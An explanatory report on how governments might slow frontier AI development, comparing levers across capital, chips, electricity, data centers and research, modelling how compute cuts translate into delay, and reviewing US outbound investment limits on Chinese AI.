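# Where slowing AI costs least: the links from investment to capability compared

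## The loop from money to capability, and how to judge a brake on it

Building an advanced AI system costs a great deal of money before it earns any. A developer pays for specialised chips, buildings to hold them and electricity to run them. Its engineers use this equipment to train a model, adjusting billions of internal settings until the model performs well, and the developer sells access to it. Sales, and hopes of larger sales, increase the price investors will pay for a share of the company, which lets it raise money for the next, bigger batch of chips.

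The loop has seven links: capital, chips, electricity, data centers, research and training, sales, and valuation. A government that wanted to slow AI could act on any of them. Governments already act on several, through export controls, limits on grid connections and moratoriums on construction, often for reasons unrelated to the dangers of AI. How much such measures delay AI, and how much is given up for that delay, vary a great deal from link to link.

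### Once round the loop

The largest sums come from the hyperscalers, the few companies that own the most data centers. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) tallies what four of them expect to spend on equipment and buildings in 2026: about $220 billion at Amazon, $195–205 billion at Google, $170 billion at Microsoft and $135–145 billion at Meta, for a total of $720–740 billion. In the third quarter alone they spent over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. For 2027, Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more", and Fitzgerald thinks a combined trillion dollars is likely.

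Other totals are higher because they include more. The data firm FactSet's July estimate of nearly $800 billion, reported in EconoTimes' *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (2026), includes finance leases and customers' prepayments. The market researcher TrendForce adds Oracle and four Chinese companies (ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu), for a total of $957 billion in 2026 and over $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.

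Until recently the hyperscalers could pay for this out of their other businesses, but that is getting harder. Fitzgerald puts the four companies' combined free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, at $62 billion over the past twelve months, down from $209 billion a year before. In the latest quarter it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta. The more of the build-out that lenders and shareholders have to finance, the more the loop depends on what they think AI is worth.

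Much of the money goes to one chip designer. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October, including $107.6 billion from data center products. Its net profit was $65.3 billion, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). That is more than half of its revenue, a sign that it has few close competitors. Hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion of the data center products, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The other $47.5 billion came from industrial firms, other businesses and "neoclouds", smaller companies that borrow to buy AI chips and rent them out. Sales to these buyers nearly tripled in a year. Nvidia does have some competition, since Google designs its own AI chips and has begun selling systems built on them.

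Electricity has replaced floor space as the main bottleneck for new data centers, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *超大規模雲端商拚AI基建 2026年資本支出估破6000億美元* (2026). In 2023 American data centers used about 176 terawatt-hours, some 4% of the country's electricity. AI accounted for a tenth to a fifth of that, or less than 1% of national use. That figure predates most of the spending above, so AI's share must be considerably larger now.

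Hyperscalers control 48% of the world's data center capacity, according to Synergy Research Group figures reported by 商傳媒. They built 60% of that share themselves and lease the rest. Leased capacity can also be delayed, and Microsoft cut its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering it.

The research link consists of a few laboratories, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. They employ few people but use a lot of compute, the work that AI chips do. In July 2026, the researcher Andrew Trask counted about 26,000 employees on LinkedIn at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's AI arm combined, according to Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Machines are also doing a growing share of the work. Anthropic disclosed in June that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's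 dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

The laboratories sell their models directly and through the hyperscalers' cloud services, whose revenue indicates how strong demand is. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in the third quarter and Microsoft's grew 48%. Microsoft's finance chief said that demand still exceeded supply. At the last link, investors use such results to value the companies, though strong growth does not always raise valuations. Alphabet, Google's parent, lost about $500 billion of market value in a day that same week. Axios estimates that roughly 40% of the American stock market now depends on expectations about AI, so a brake on any earlier link would also affect many pension accounts.

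### What pacing means, and who wants it

Pacing means deliberately delaying the creation of AI systems above a given capability. The delay counts from when someone would otherwise have built them, so an industry can pace itself and still move fast.

The word became common through "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter that employees of the leading AI companies published on 28 July 2026. The commentator Zvi counted 1,224 signatures a day later, and the total later passed 1,300. Nearly 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed by the first evening, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao.

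They wrote that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, that the resulting systems could outrun human understanding and control, and that society "may need the option to buy time". Because competition keeps any one company or country from slowing alone, they asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools that would make a joint slowdown possible. They did not ask anyone to slow down. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) cites several people who similarly said that the laboratories want neutral, government-backed rules that bind every company at once and let each check on the others.

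Others have since gone further. In a September statement from the New York State Assembly (2026), the legislators behind three state AI safety laws called on the laboratories to agree immediately on a pacing framework. On 30 November Amodei and OpenAI's leaders each published proposals for limits. VandeHei and Allen (2026) pointed out in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that no new law had followed by 2 December.

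The letter has several kinds of critics. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, finds it too mild. He argues that if engineers disagreed this badly about the safety of a bridge, the authorities would close it.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that favours faster innovation, takes the risks seriously but calls the word "pacing" vague. Its researchers found good evidence that AI is taking over more research tasks, but much weaker evidence that this is speeding up AI progress overall. In August 2026, independent benchmarks from the research group Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration. IFP therefore proposes a conditional version of pacing. Experts would specify in advance which kinds of automated research are dangerous and at what level. If a company crossed the line, the government would give it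 incentives to move chips and staff to serving customers, building applications, or making further automation safer. AI might still improve much faster under this regime than it does today.

David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council and formerly the White House's AI "czar", objects to the whole project. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September Sacks told the laboratories they were free to slow down on their own, and that AI should be subject to liability for defective products rather than a system of approvals. After Amodei's November proposals, he accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes the rules to keep competitors out. The argument rests on fixed costs. A laboratory with one family of models and billions in revenue can easily pay for audits and resident inspectors,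 but a business that adapts dozens of small models for its own use would face a similar bill for each of them.

The fixed-cost argument is strong against rules that charge per model. It is weaker against a rule that applies only above a compute threshold that only the largest laboratories can afford to reach, though even that rule would favour them over a challenger about to reach the threshold. A company that follows the advice to slow down voluntarily loses customers to those that do not, which is the problem the signatories described.

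### Four tests for a brake

Because these disputes turn so much on what a particular measure would do, it helps to put the same questions to each one.

**Concentration.** This criterion is how few companies or sites a rule would have to cover to reach nearly the whole supply. A link is a chokepoint if a handful would be enough, and chips come closest to that. Data centers fall in between, with hyperscalers holding about half of world capacity. Electricity is spread across hundreds of utilities and local regulators, and shareholders are more scattered still.

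**Substitutability.** Developers facing a restriction may switch to another supplier, move the work abroad, or find methods that need fewer chips. They may also comply and lose their place to a rival the restriction doesn't cover. Leakage is the share of a restriction's effect lost in these ways. It tends to grow with time, since a buyer who cannot get grid power this year may have a private gas plant in three years.

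**Enforcement cost.** Enforcement requires people to write the rules, inspect sites and catch violators. Inside one country this can be cheap. IFP wants at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American government's AI testing body. That is about 0.01% of what the four hyperscalers are spending. IFP also thinks the threat of legal action might be enough to enforce domestic limits without new technology. Enforcement between rival countries costs more, because each would need a way to verify what happens inside the other's data centers. Even a voluntary agreement among companies could break antitrust law, a problem that OpenAI researcher Geoff Penington raised when signing the letter.

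**Side effects.** A ban on new data centers would slow AI research, but it would also take capacity from everyone who wanted to use existing AI for other purposes. IFP therefore ranks such bans among the "draconian" responses that it hopes good preparation will prevent. Hospitals, shareholders and construction workers could also be harmed. Two of IFP's criteria for a good measure concern side effects. The measure should not systematically put cautious laboratories and countries at a disadvantage, and it should not create a regulator that a few companies could use for their own ends.

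### When a brake starts to bite

A rule limiting the supply of new chips leaves every installed chip running. Google expects its servers to last about six years and its data centers seven to forty, so existing equipment would not wear out soon enough to help slow AI.

Suppose the industry bought one unit of chips six years ago and has doubled its purchases every year since, which is not far from the recent trend. It bought 32 units in the past year and now owns 63. If a government banned all new chips today, one unit would reach the end of its life over the following year, leaving 62. Without the ban, the industry would buy another 64 units, retire the same one, and own 126. After a year, the ban would therefore have cut compute to about half of what it would have been, even though almost all the existing chips would still be in use. Progress might not slow by half, because better methods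 make up for some of the missing chips.

Contracts delay the effect further. Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September, according to Fitzgerald's figures. A government could exempt such contracts and accept the delay, or override them and count the damages as part of the policy's cost.

A rule on how chips are used, such as a limit on the share a laboratory may devote to research, applies to all installed chips the day it takes effect. It is also easy to lift, whereas a power line not started in 2027 will still be missing in 2029. The drawback is that inspectors can count chips much more easily than they can tell what the chips are doing.

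### A yardstick

One formula brings the tests together:

cost per month of net delay = (enforcement cost + side-effect cost) ÷ (months of delay × (1 − leakage))

Net delay is the delay that remains after leakage. Concentration affects both the numerator and the denominator of the fraction, though it isn't a separate term, because a chokepoint is cheaper to police and harder to get around.

Suppose one lever costs $60 billion, including enforcement and side effects, and would delay advanced AI by six months before leakage. If leakage removes half of that effect, the net delay is three months, at $20 billion per month. A second lever costs $10 billion and would delay advanced AI by two months, but loses a tenth of that to leakage. Its net delay is 1.8 months, at about $5.6 billion per month.

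The small lever costs much less per month of delay. Better enforcement of the big lever would not change that, because even with no leakage it would still cost $10 billion a month. The small lever would have to leak by three quarters before the two cost the same. But the small lever can provide at most two months of delay. A government that believed it needed three would have to use the expensive lever or find several small ones, and delays from separate levers may not add up. For instance, a chip shortage adds little delay if the data centers that would have housed the chips are already late.

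Every number in the formula will be a guess, and leakage will usually be the least reliable. Changes in leakage matter most when it is already high. If the big lever's leakage goes from 50% to 80%, its price per month rises from $20 billion to $50 billion.

The formula also leaves out the benefits that the delayed systems would have brought, such as the faster growth and new cures that IFP warns against postponing lightly. Side-effect cost covers only harm to people and businesses outside the target. These benefits are lost in every month of delay, whichever lever causes it, so they matter more to whether anyone should slow AI than to the choice among levers.

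The formula also treats a month that researchers use well the same as one they waste. One commentator, in reactions collected by Zvi, used to think slowing down was pointless because a year's pause in the days of GPT-2, a crude language model from 2019, would have changed nothing. After seeing how much AI agents speed up the best safety researchers, the commentator now thinks six months could be decisive. If so, the same delay is more useful late than early, especially if the brake leaves safety teams their chips.

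Finally, the formula assigns no value to an unused brake. If a government pays for inspection tools and agreements but never uses them, it gains zero months of delay, so the cost per month is infinite. Yet the signatories of the July letter were asking for the ability to slow down. Spending on that ability is better compared with insurance, which people buy hoping never to need it.

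## How much delay a cut in compute buys

Export controls, power shortages, building bans and expensive loans would all slow AI by leaving laboratories with less compute than they would otherwise have had. Comparing them requires estimating how many months of delay a given loss of compute causes. That estimate depends mostly on whether AI methods keep improving when the supply of compute stops growing, which researchers still dispute.

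### Effective compute

A developer can make a better model by spending more operations on training it, or by finding a method that gets more out of each operation. Effective compute combines the two:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

Suppose a laboratory uses four times as many operations each year, and each year its methods need only a sixth as many operations to reach a given result. Its effective compute then grows 24-fold a year, or 576-fold over two years. A milestone that needs 576 times today's effective compute is therefore two years away.

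Now a government freezes the laboratory's physical compute. If researchers go on improving their methods sixfold a year regardless, effective compute takes about three and a half years to grow 576-fold, so the freeze has bought a year and a half. In general:

delay from a freeze = years to the milestone × (log of yearly compute growth ÷ log of yearly algorithmic growth)

Researchers find better methods partly by running experiments, which need compute. If algorithmic progress depends entirely on growing compute, a freeze on compute eventually stops algorithmic progress too, and the milestone never arrives.

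The two assumptions also give different delays for milder measures. If compute doubles every year instead of quadrupling, the milestone arrives after about 2.6 years when algorithms are independent of compute, and after four years when they depend on it. If a laboratory instead loses half its compute once, which is six months' worth of growth, and then resumes its old growth, it ends up about six months behind in the dependent case and less than three months behind in the independent case.

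### Algorithms that follow compute

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) gives the fullest argument that AI capability depends on compute. It measures capability by "time horizon", a metric from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. An AI agent's time horizon is the length of the software tasks it can complete with a given reliability, measured by the hours they take a skilled person. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon at 50% reliability doubled about every seven months, while compute also grew exponentially.

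Their model has two equations. One makes the time horizon a function of effective compute and nothing else. The other, which they take from the economics of growth, describes how fast researchers improve algorithms:

rate of improvement in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is algorithmic efficiency and E is the compute used for experiments. The exponent λ sets how much more researchers discover when they can run more experiments, and β sets how much harder ideas become to find as the easy ones run out. When E grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E, which the authors estimate happens within months. Compute growth then drives both parts of effective compute, so halving compute growth halves the growth of the time horizon.

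Under the equation, a compute freeze slows progress but doesn't stop it completely. With the growth rates from the example above, and assuming that doubling experiments doubles the rate of discovery (λ = 1), algorithms improve about threefold in the first year of a freeze instead of sixfold, and less than sixfold over two years instead of 36-fold. The milestone that was two years away is then nearly a century away, which is effectively a stop.

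Part of this has been tested on two families of openly available models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Within each family the developer kept the methods nearly constant and varied the size, so differences in performance come mostly from compute. With time horizon and training compute both on logarithmic scales, a single slope explained 91% of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between families and benchmarks. The figure rose to 95% after a correction for the largest Llama model, which was short of data because Meta trained every size on the same text. The slope is about 0.45, so ten times the compute gives a time horizon nearly three times as long.

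This is decent evidence that more compute lengthens time horizons when methods stay the same. It can't show that more compute leads to better methods, because the test holds methods fixed. That part of the theory rests on the growth equation and on history, which is weak evidence here because compute, money and staff all rose together. When human researchers are added to the equation, using figures estimated for OpenAI, halving compute growth still cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45%.

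The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, which follow the historical trend until about 2028 and then grow more slowly, and assumes that the slower growth of 2029–2030 continues. Under this forecast, AI can do month-long tasks at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. It reaches 80% reliability on them seven years later than the historical trend implies.

The delay is longer at 80% reliability because that milestone is further off, so more of the progress toward it falls in the slow period. Milestones that laboratories reach before 2028 are not delayed. The same would be true if a government imposed the slowdown in 2028. The results are also sensitive to the slope, which seemed to flatten slightly for the largest models. Allowing for this increased the delay in reaching week-long tasks at 50% reliability from two years to seven.

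### Ideas that cost little to find

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute researchers used to develop 36 techniques that went into training Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese open model, or their predecessors. For each technique, Barnett added up the operations in the original paper's experiments and noted the size of the hardware. The Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on a machine with eight graphics chips. A quarter of the techniques took almost no operations. These were mostly faster ways to do the same mathematics, though testing them often required many chips for a short time.

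Barnett then imagined that a cap had been in force all along. A cap equal to the compute that trained GPT-2 would have ruled out only about half the techniques, as would a cap of eight H100s, Nvidia's standard AI chip of 2023. He thinks these shares overstate the effect, because researchers under a cap would have found ways to use less compute. He would like to see algorithmic progress slowed, but he concluded that caps alone are unlikely to slow it dramatically.

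If the lost half of the techniques had been worth as much as the other half, algorithmic efficiency would improve about 2.4-fold a year instead of sixfold, and a milestone that would have taken two years would take seven if compute were frozen.

The innovations that Barnett's GPT-2 cap would have blocked probably contributed less to efficiency than those it would have allowed. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the efficiency gains it measured (on a logarithmic scale, at 2023 levels of compute) to the switch from an older design to the Transformer. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and training data. The Transformer fits easily under the cap, but the study that found the better balance used about 10²³ operations, which exceeds it.

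Other gaps in Barnett's catalogue make ideas seem to take less compute to develop than they do. It counts published experiments but omits failures, which may have used far more compute. It often omits the later work of checking that a technique still works in large models, and it doesn't cover closed laboratories or the training stages after pretraining.

Barnett's data also show that, among techniques that used a significant amount of compute, the operations used per technique grew about 2.5-fold a year. On that trend, the median new technique in 2028 would take 10²⁴ operations and about a thousand H100s. Barnett writes that caps at that level, 10 to 100 times below what the leading models of 2025 used for training, might slow algorithmic progress. The increase in compute per technique fits the growth equation's idea that discoveries get harder, but it could also mean that researchers use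 more chips when they have more.

### What has driven recent progress

Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and some of these advanced the frontier. backslashN (2026) pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform* that this total includes reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards. A reply there noted that Anthropic's largest models may have used more, since the claim covers only "most" of the models.

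Kaplan's figures are strong evidence that a laboratory can get a long way without ever-larger training runs, but they are little evidence on whether it could do so without more compute. A final training run uses a small part of a laboratory's compute, a tenth of its research compute in one calculation by Whitfill and colleagues. Anthropic could have kept its final runs the same size while using far more compute on the experiments that made them efficient. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

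Direct estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely:

- *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares several. One, from the falling price of running open models after removing gains in hardware, comes to 3.2-fold a year. Another, from the compute needed for pretraining between 2012 and 2023, comes to about 2.7-fold.
- The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold.
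- Whitfill and colleagues get 3.5-fold from time horizons, with a confidence interval that runs from about 2 to 37.
- *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts it at about sixfold. A direct check on individual models gave a median of tenfold and a range from 2 to 400, and its authors call that method quite unreliable.

The numbers for compute are firmer. The compute used to train leading language models grows about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), but the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows only 2.5-fold. Training compute can keep growing faster than chip sales only if laboratories take a larger share of all chips. Epoch AI expects that within a few years the top laboratories may have so large a share that their growth depends on total chip production. A freeze would then remove less growth, because compute would have been growing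 more slowly anyway.

With these figures in place of the invented ones, and algorithms still improving independently, a freeze today would move a milestone from two years away to the following:

| Algorithmic gain per year | Compute would have grown 5× a year | Compute would have grown 2.5× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 6.6 years | 4.6 years |
| 3× | 4.9 years | 3.7 years |
| 6× | 3.8 years | 3.0 years |
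| 10× | 3.4 years | 2.8 years |

Even if algorithmic progress does not depend on compute, a complete freeze on compute would delay a milestone otherwise two years away by between ten months and four and a half years. No measure now in use comes close to a complete freeze.

Progress has also sped up, whereas Whitfill and colleagues start by assuming constant growth. The best score on Epoch AI's index of capabilities has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before, and METR's time horizon began growing 40% faster in October 2024. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025.

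In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread running since 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist doubts that AI systems helping with research caused Anthropic's recent jump in capabilities. OpenAI's capabilities began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced models that reason at length before answering and trained them with large-scale reinforcement learning. AI agents were too weak then to explain that speedup. Anthropic's pace doubled in late 2025 and the pattern looks much the same, so it may be the same change arriving later. If so, it was a one-off gain from a new way of spending compute, and a freeze imposed now would not have to counter a self-sustaining acceleration. The argument doesn't cover the fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss during 2026, since pretraining comes before reinforcement learning.

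Newer data may not settle the matter quickly. METR staff find that models are becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

### Methods that pay off only at scale

The independent case assumes that new methods help as much on frozen compute as on growing compute, but many don't. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* finds that in very small training runs of 10¹⁶ operations, a decade of new methods may have improved efficiency only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain from better hardware. An earlier study that included large models put the decade's gain from new methods at 22,000-fold.

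Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on every combination of the public model designs and datasets of 2019 to 2025. Better data had made training 12 times as efficient, while better designs had made it only 3.7 times as efficient. They think design work mainly kept training from breaking down as models and clusters grew. That work would lose much of its value under a freeze, when nobody is building a bigger cluster. Data work would keep its value, although large models may gain less from careful data selection than the small ones in the experiment.

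Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought shows how this can mislead a forecast. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), he supposes that a company trains its best model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Matching the 2026 model with the 2025 methods would have taken 10²⁶ operations, so the new methods look 3.3 times as efficient. But part of that gain exists only because the 2026 run was bigger. If the company had trained with the new methods and 10²⁵ operations, the old methods might have needed only 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match the result, a gain of 2.5 times.

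Davidson considers the difference small, because laboratories probably measure their progress every few months and compute doesn't grow much in that time. The difference matters more in a compute freeze. With his made-up numbers, a freeze would delay a milestone from two years away to 3.8 years away if the larger figure is right, and to five years away if the smaller figure is right.

MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* uses history to make a broader version of the argument, that progress in algorithms and data depends on compute. It argues that many essential ideas existed long before anyone could show their value, and that more compute would have shown researchers sooner which ones to pursue. If so, a cap on compute could allow the experiments behind a technique like the Transformer and still delay the discovery of how useful it was.

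### When AI does the research

So far people have done the research, and freezing the supply of chips doesn't increase their number. AI systems that do research run on the chips, so when a method makes them twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many of them to look for the next method. Improvements in algorithms could then lead to further improvements even with compute fixed. Whitfill and colleagues assume this doesn't happen, and say their forecasts hold only until it does.

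Whether progress would speed up or peter out depends on a number that Davidson calls r:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth rate of research inputs

If r is 2, doubling the research effort doubles efficiency twice, which provides four times the effort for the next round. When r is above 1, each round goes faster than the last, which Davidson and others call a software intelligence explosion. When r is below 1, each round yields less than the one before and progress fades.

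In the growth equation, r is λ/β. If r is exactly 1, algorithms keep improving at a constant rate with compute frozen, and the milestone from the opening example arrives after three and a half years, even though algorithms need research inputs to improve. The milestone arrives sooner if r is above 1 and later, possibly much later, if r is below 1.

For OpenAI, Whitfill and colleagues use an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β, just below the threshold of 1. But that estimate treats labour as only about two thirds of the research input and experiments as the rest. If AI labour multiplies while the compute for experiments stays fixed, the figure drops to about 0.64, and progress fades. Correcting for methods that work only at scale would lower it again. But more efficient methods can reduce the compute each experiment needs, and better AI researchers may waste fewer experiments. These estimates rest on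 one company's history with human staff, so they can't rule out either fading or self-sustaining progress.

For now, a shortage of compute for experiments seems to be limiting AI progress. The forum post *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that when AI assistance makes engineers 1.6 times as fast, overall AI progress becomes only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, because engineering is one part of research labour and labour is one input among several. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish expects progress to accelerate as AI takes on more of the work on algorithms, even without much larger training runs, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

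Automating AI research would change the effect of a cut in chip supply. While people do the research, fewer new chips mean fewer experiments and a slower search for methods. Once AI does it, the chips already installed run both the experiments and the AI researchers, so a ban on new chips would stop neither. Limiting the share of installed chips that labs may use for research would still slow it. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimates that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year.

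## Capital: American limits on investing in Chinese AI

Developers pay for much of their compute with investors' money, so a government could try to slow them by restricting investment. The United States has done this to Chinese developers since 2 January 2025, when the Treasury's Outbound Investment Security Program took effect. The program is meant to stop American money and expertise from strengthening China's military and intelligence services, not to slow AI in general, but it is the clearest example of a government restricting investment in AI companies.

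### What Americans may not fund

President Biden ordered the program in August 2023. It restricts investment by American citizens, residents and companies in three Chinese industries: semiconductors, quantum computing and AI. The U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Rule* (2024) covers purchases of shares or convertible debt, joint ventures, new businesses in China, and stakes in foreign funds that then make such investments. It covers a loan only if the loan gives the lender something like ownership, such as a share of profits or a board seat.

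For AI, the treatment of a deal depends on what the Chinese company's systems are for and how much compute went into training them. Some deals are illegal, and others are legal if the investor reports them. On 22 October 2026 Treasury proposed a single ban instead:

| The Chinese company develops an AI system that... | Rule in force | October 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| is meant for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use | Banned | Banned |
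| took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, or 10²⁴ if mainly on biological sequence data | Banned | Banned |
| took more than 10²³ operations, or is meant for uses such as hacking tools or controlling robots | Must report | Banned |
| fits none of these descriptions | Allowed | Banned |

The ban's compute thresholds, summarised by the law firm Pillsbury, soon became outdated. DeepSeek-V3 took roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so a company that had built nothing larger would have stayed under the main threshold. And if better methods cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year, a system that took 10²⁵ operations when the rule began would take about 10²⁴ two years later. Treasury dropped the thresholds because the technology is moving too fast for any single number, according to Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026). The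 new definition covers software agents, robots, self-driving cars and drones. WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026) explains that the proposal calls them all "super intelligence" systems, the administration's name for AI.

In December 2025 Congress passed the COINS Act, which put the program into statute. The program had previously rested on an emergency order that any president could withdraw. The act extended it to Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia, and to Venezuela while the Maduro regime lasted, according to Orrick's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Treasury Oversight of U.S. Outbound Investments* (2025). The act also added technologies such as supercomputing and hypersonic weapons. Treasury must issue an updated final rule by 13 March 2027, and the act lapses after seven years unless Congress renews it.

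### How Treasury enforces it

The Office of Global Transactions, a small unit in Treasury, runs the program. It does not approve deals in advance. As Nixon Peabody (2024) pointed out, investors could not ask for an advisory opinion, so they have to investigate each company themselves. If a problem emerges, Treasury judges whether they made a reasonable inquiry and holds it against them if they avoided finding out. The COINS Act requires Treasury to set up a confidential way for investors to ask beforehand.

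Violators face a civil penalty of $368,136 (a 2024 figure that rises with inflation) or twice the value of the deal, whichever is greater. Wilful violations carry criminal fines of up to $1 million and prison terms of up to 20 years, according to Gibson Dunn's *Much Ado About Outbound* (2024).

Treasury has announced one penalty. In April 2025 a Chinese fund controlled by the American company Amidi put about $92,478 into Noematrix, a Shanghai company that develops AI for robots. Amidi did not report the investment and was fined $200,000, according to *Treasury Issues First Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program, Fining Amidi $200,000* (2026). The investment was legal. Treasury found it through routine monitoring and did not explain how it set the fine (方, *美國財政部開首筆對中AI投資罰單 投資人未申報遭罰*, 2026).

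A fine of more than twice the stake gives small investors a reason to report. The case shows little about whether Treasury could catch a large investor trying to hide a banned deal. The program received about 100 reports in its first 21 months, according to U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026).

### American money before and after

American investors were once major backers of Chinese AI. From 2015 to 2021 they took part in deals worth over $40 billion with 251 Chinese AI companies, according to a Georgetown University study described in Nikkei Asia's *China AI startups draw early funding from U.S. investors*. The study used Crunchbase, a database that mostly records the size of whole funding rounds, so some of that money probably came from other investors in the same deals.

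American investors began pulling back from China long before the US limited investment in Chinese AI. Their venture investment in Chinese startups of all kinds fell from $17.4 billion in 2018 to under $4 billion in 2019, as Park reported in *Last Year, US Venture Investment in China Plummeted to One-Quarter*. The trade war was one reason, and a cooler Chinese technology market was another. Wang finds in *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* that deals involving foreign investors fell from 54.8% of Chinese venture deal value in 2018 to about 20% in 2023. Biden signed the order limiting American investment in August 2023, so most of the decline came before it.

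Beijing was responsible for part of the fall in American venture investment in China. In 2021 its regulators fined Alibaba a record sum and investigated the ride-hailing company DiDi as it listed in New York, an investigation that ended with DiDi leaving the exchange. Washington threatened to expel Chinese companies from American exchanges over their audits. Venture investors make their money when a startup lists or someone buys it, and American listings, the exit they preferred, were no longer available.

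The order does seem to have hastened the departure. Wang writes that many international firms split off their Chinese arms, shrank them or left in anticipation of the rule. Sequoia Capital, the best-known of the American firms in China, announced its split two months before Biden signed the order, but reports that it was coming had circulated for over a year. The share of Chinese venture money raised by dollar funds fell from nearly 14% in 2021 to barely 1% by early 2025. In the rule's first three months, Americans provided under 2% of venture funding for Chinese technology companies, according to Dealroom data in China Innovation Watch's *China's tech VC squeeze widens* (2025).

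The rule may do more to keep investors out than to drive them away. American venture capitalists still make long trips to meet Chinese founders, according to The Information's *Founders Fund, Khosla Ventures Visit China as Country's AI Prowess Rises*, and some of them would presumably invest without the rule. Other foreigners have started to return. Deals with at least one non-Chinese investor made up 3.7% of AI venture value in 2023 and 7.1% in 2025, according to *Where Capital Is Flowing in China's AI Market* (Tng and George, 2026). The share was about 22% in the first months of 2026, though a few big rounds could account for that.

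Since spring 2026 it has been even harder to tell what effect the American rule has, because China now restricts American investment too. Shopifreaks' *China restricts U.S. investment in domestic AI firms over national security concerns* (2026) reports that after Meta bought Manus, an AI startup with Chinese roots, Chinese regulators told Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance to refuse American money unless the government approved it. That restriction would remain even if the United States repealed its ban.

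### Who pays for Chinese AI now

Venture investment in Chinese AI fell by two thirds between 2021 and 2023, from $23.3 billion to $7.8 billion. It rose to $11 billion in 2024 and was $10.5 billion in 2025, the first year of the American rule, so the rule had no obvious effect on the total. In the first half of 2026, the Chinese AI industry raised more than 300 billion yuan ($44.7 billion), more than in all of 2025, according to Yicai Global's *China's AI Funding Exceeds 2025 Total in First Half* (2026).

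The state replaced much of the private money. By Wang's figures, state-owned capital made up 82% of the new money going into Chinese venture funds in 2024. Much of it moves through "guidance funds", which the government sets up to steer investment towards favoured industries. In January 2025, days after the United States tightened its export controls on chips, China created a fund of 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion) for AI startups, and within a year it launched another of 100 billion yuan for venture capital in general. Tng and George count more than 140 AI deals with government-linked investors in 2025, compared with fewer than ten a year before 2018.

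China's large technology companies also invest. Alibaba led Moonshot's $1 billion funding round in 2024, and both Alibaba and Tencent hold stakes in the robot maker Unitree. They develop their own models too, with money from their other businesses. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer, which financed its early models.

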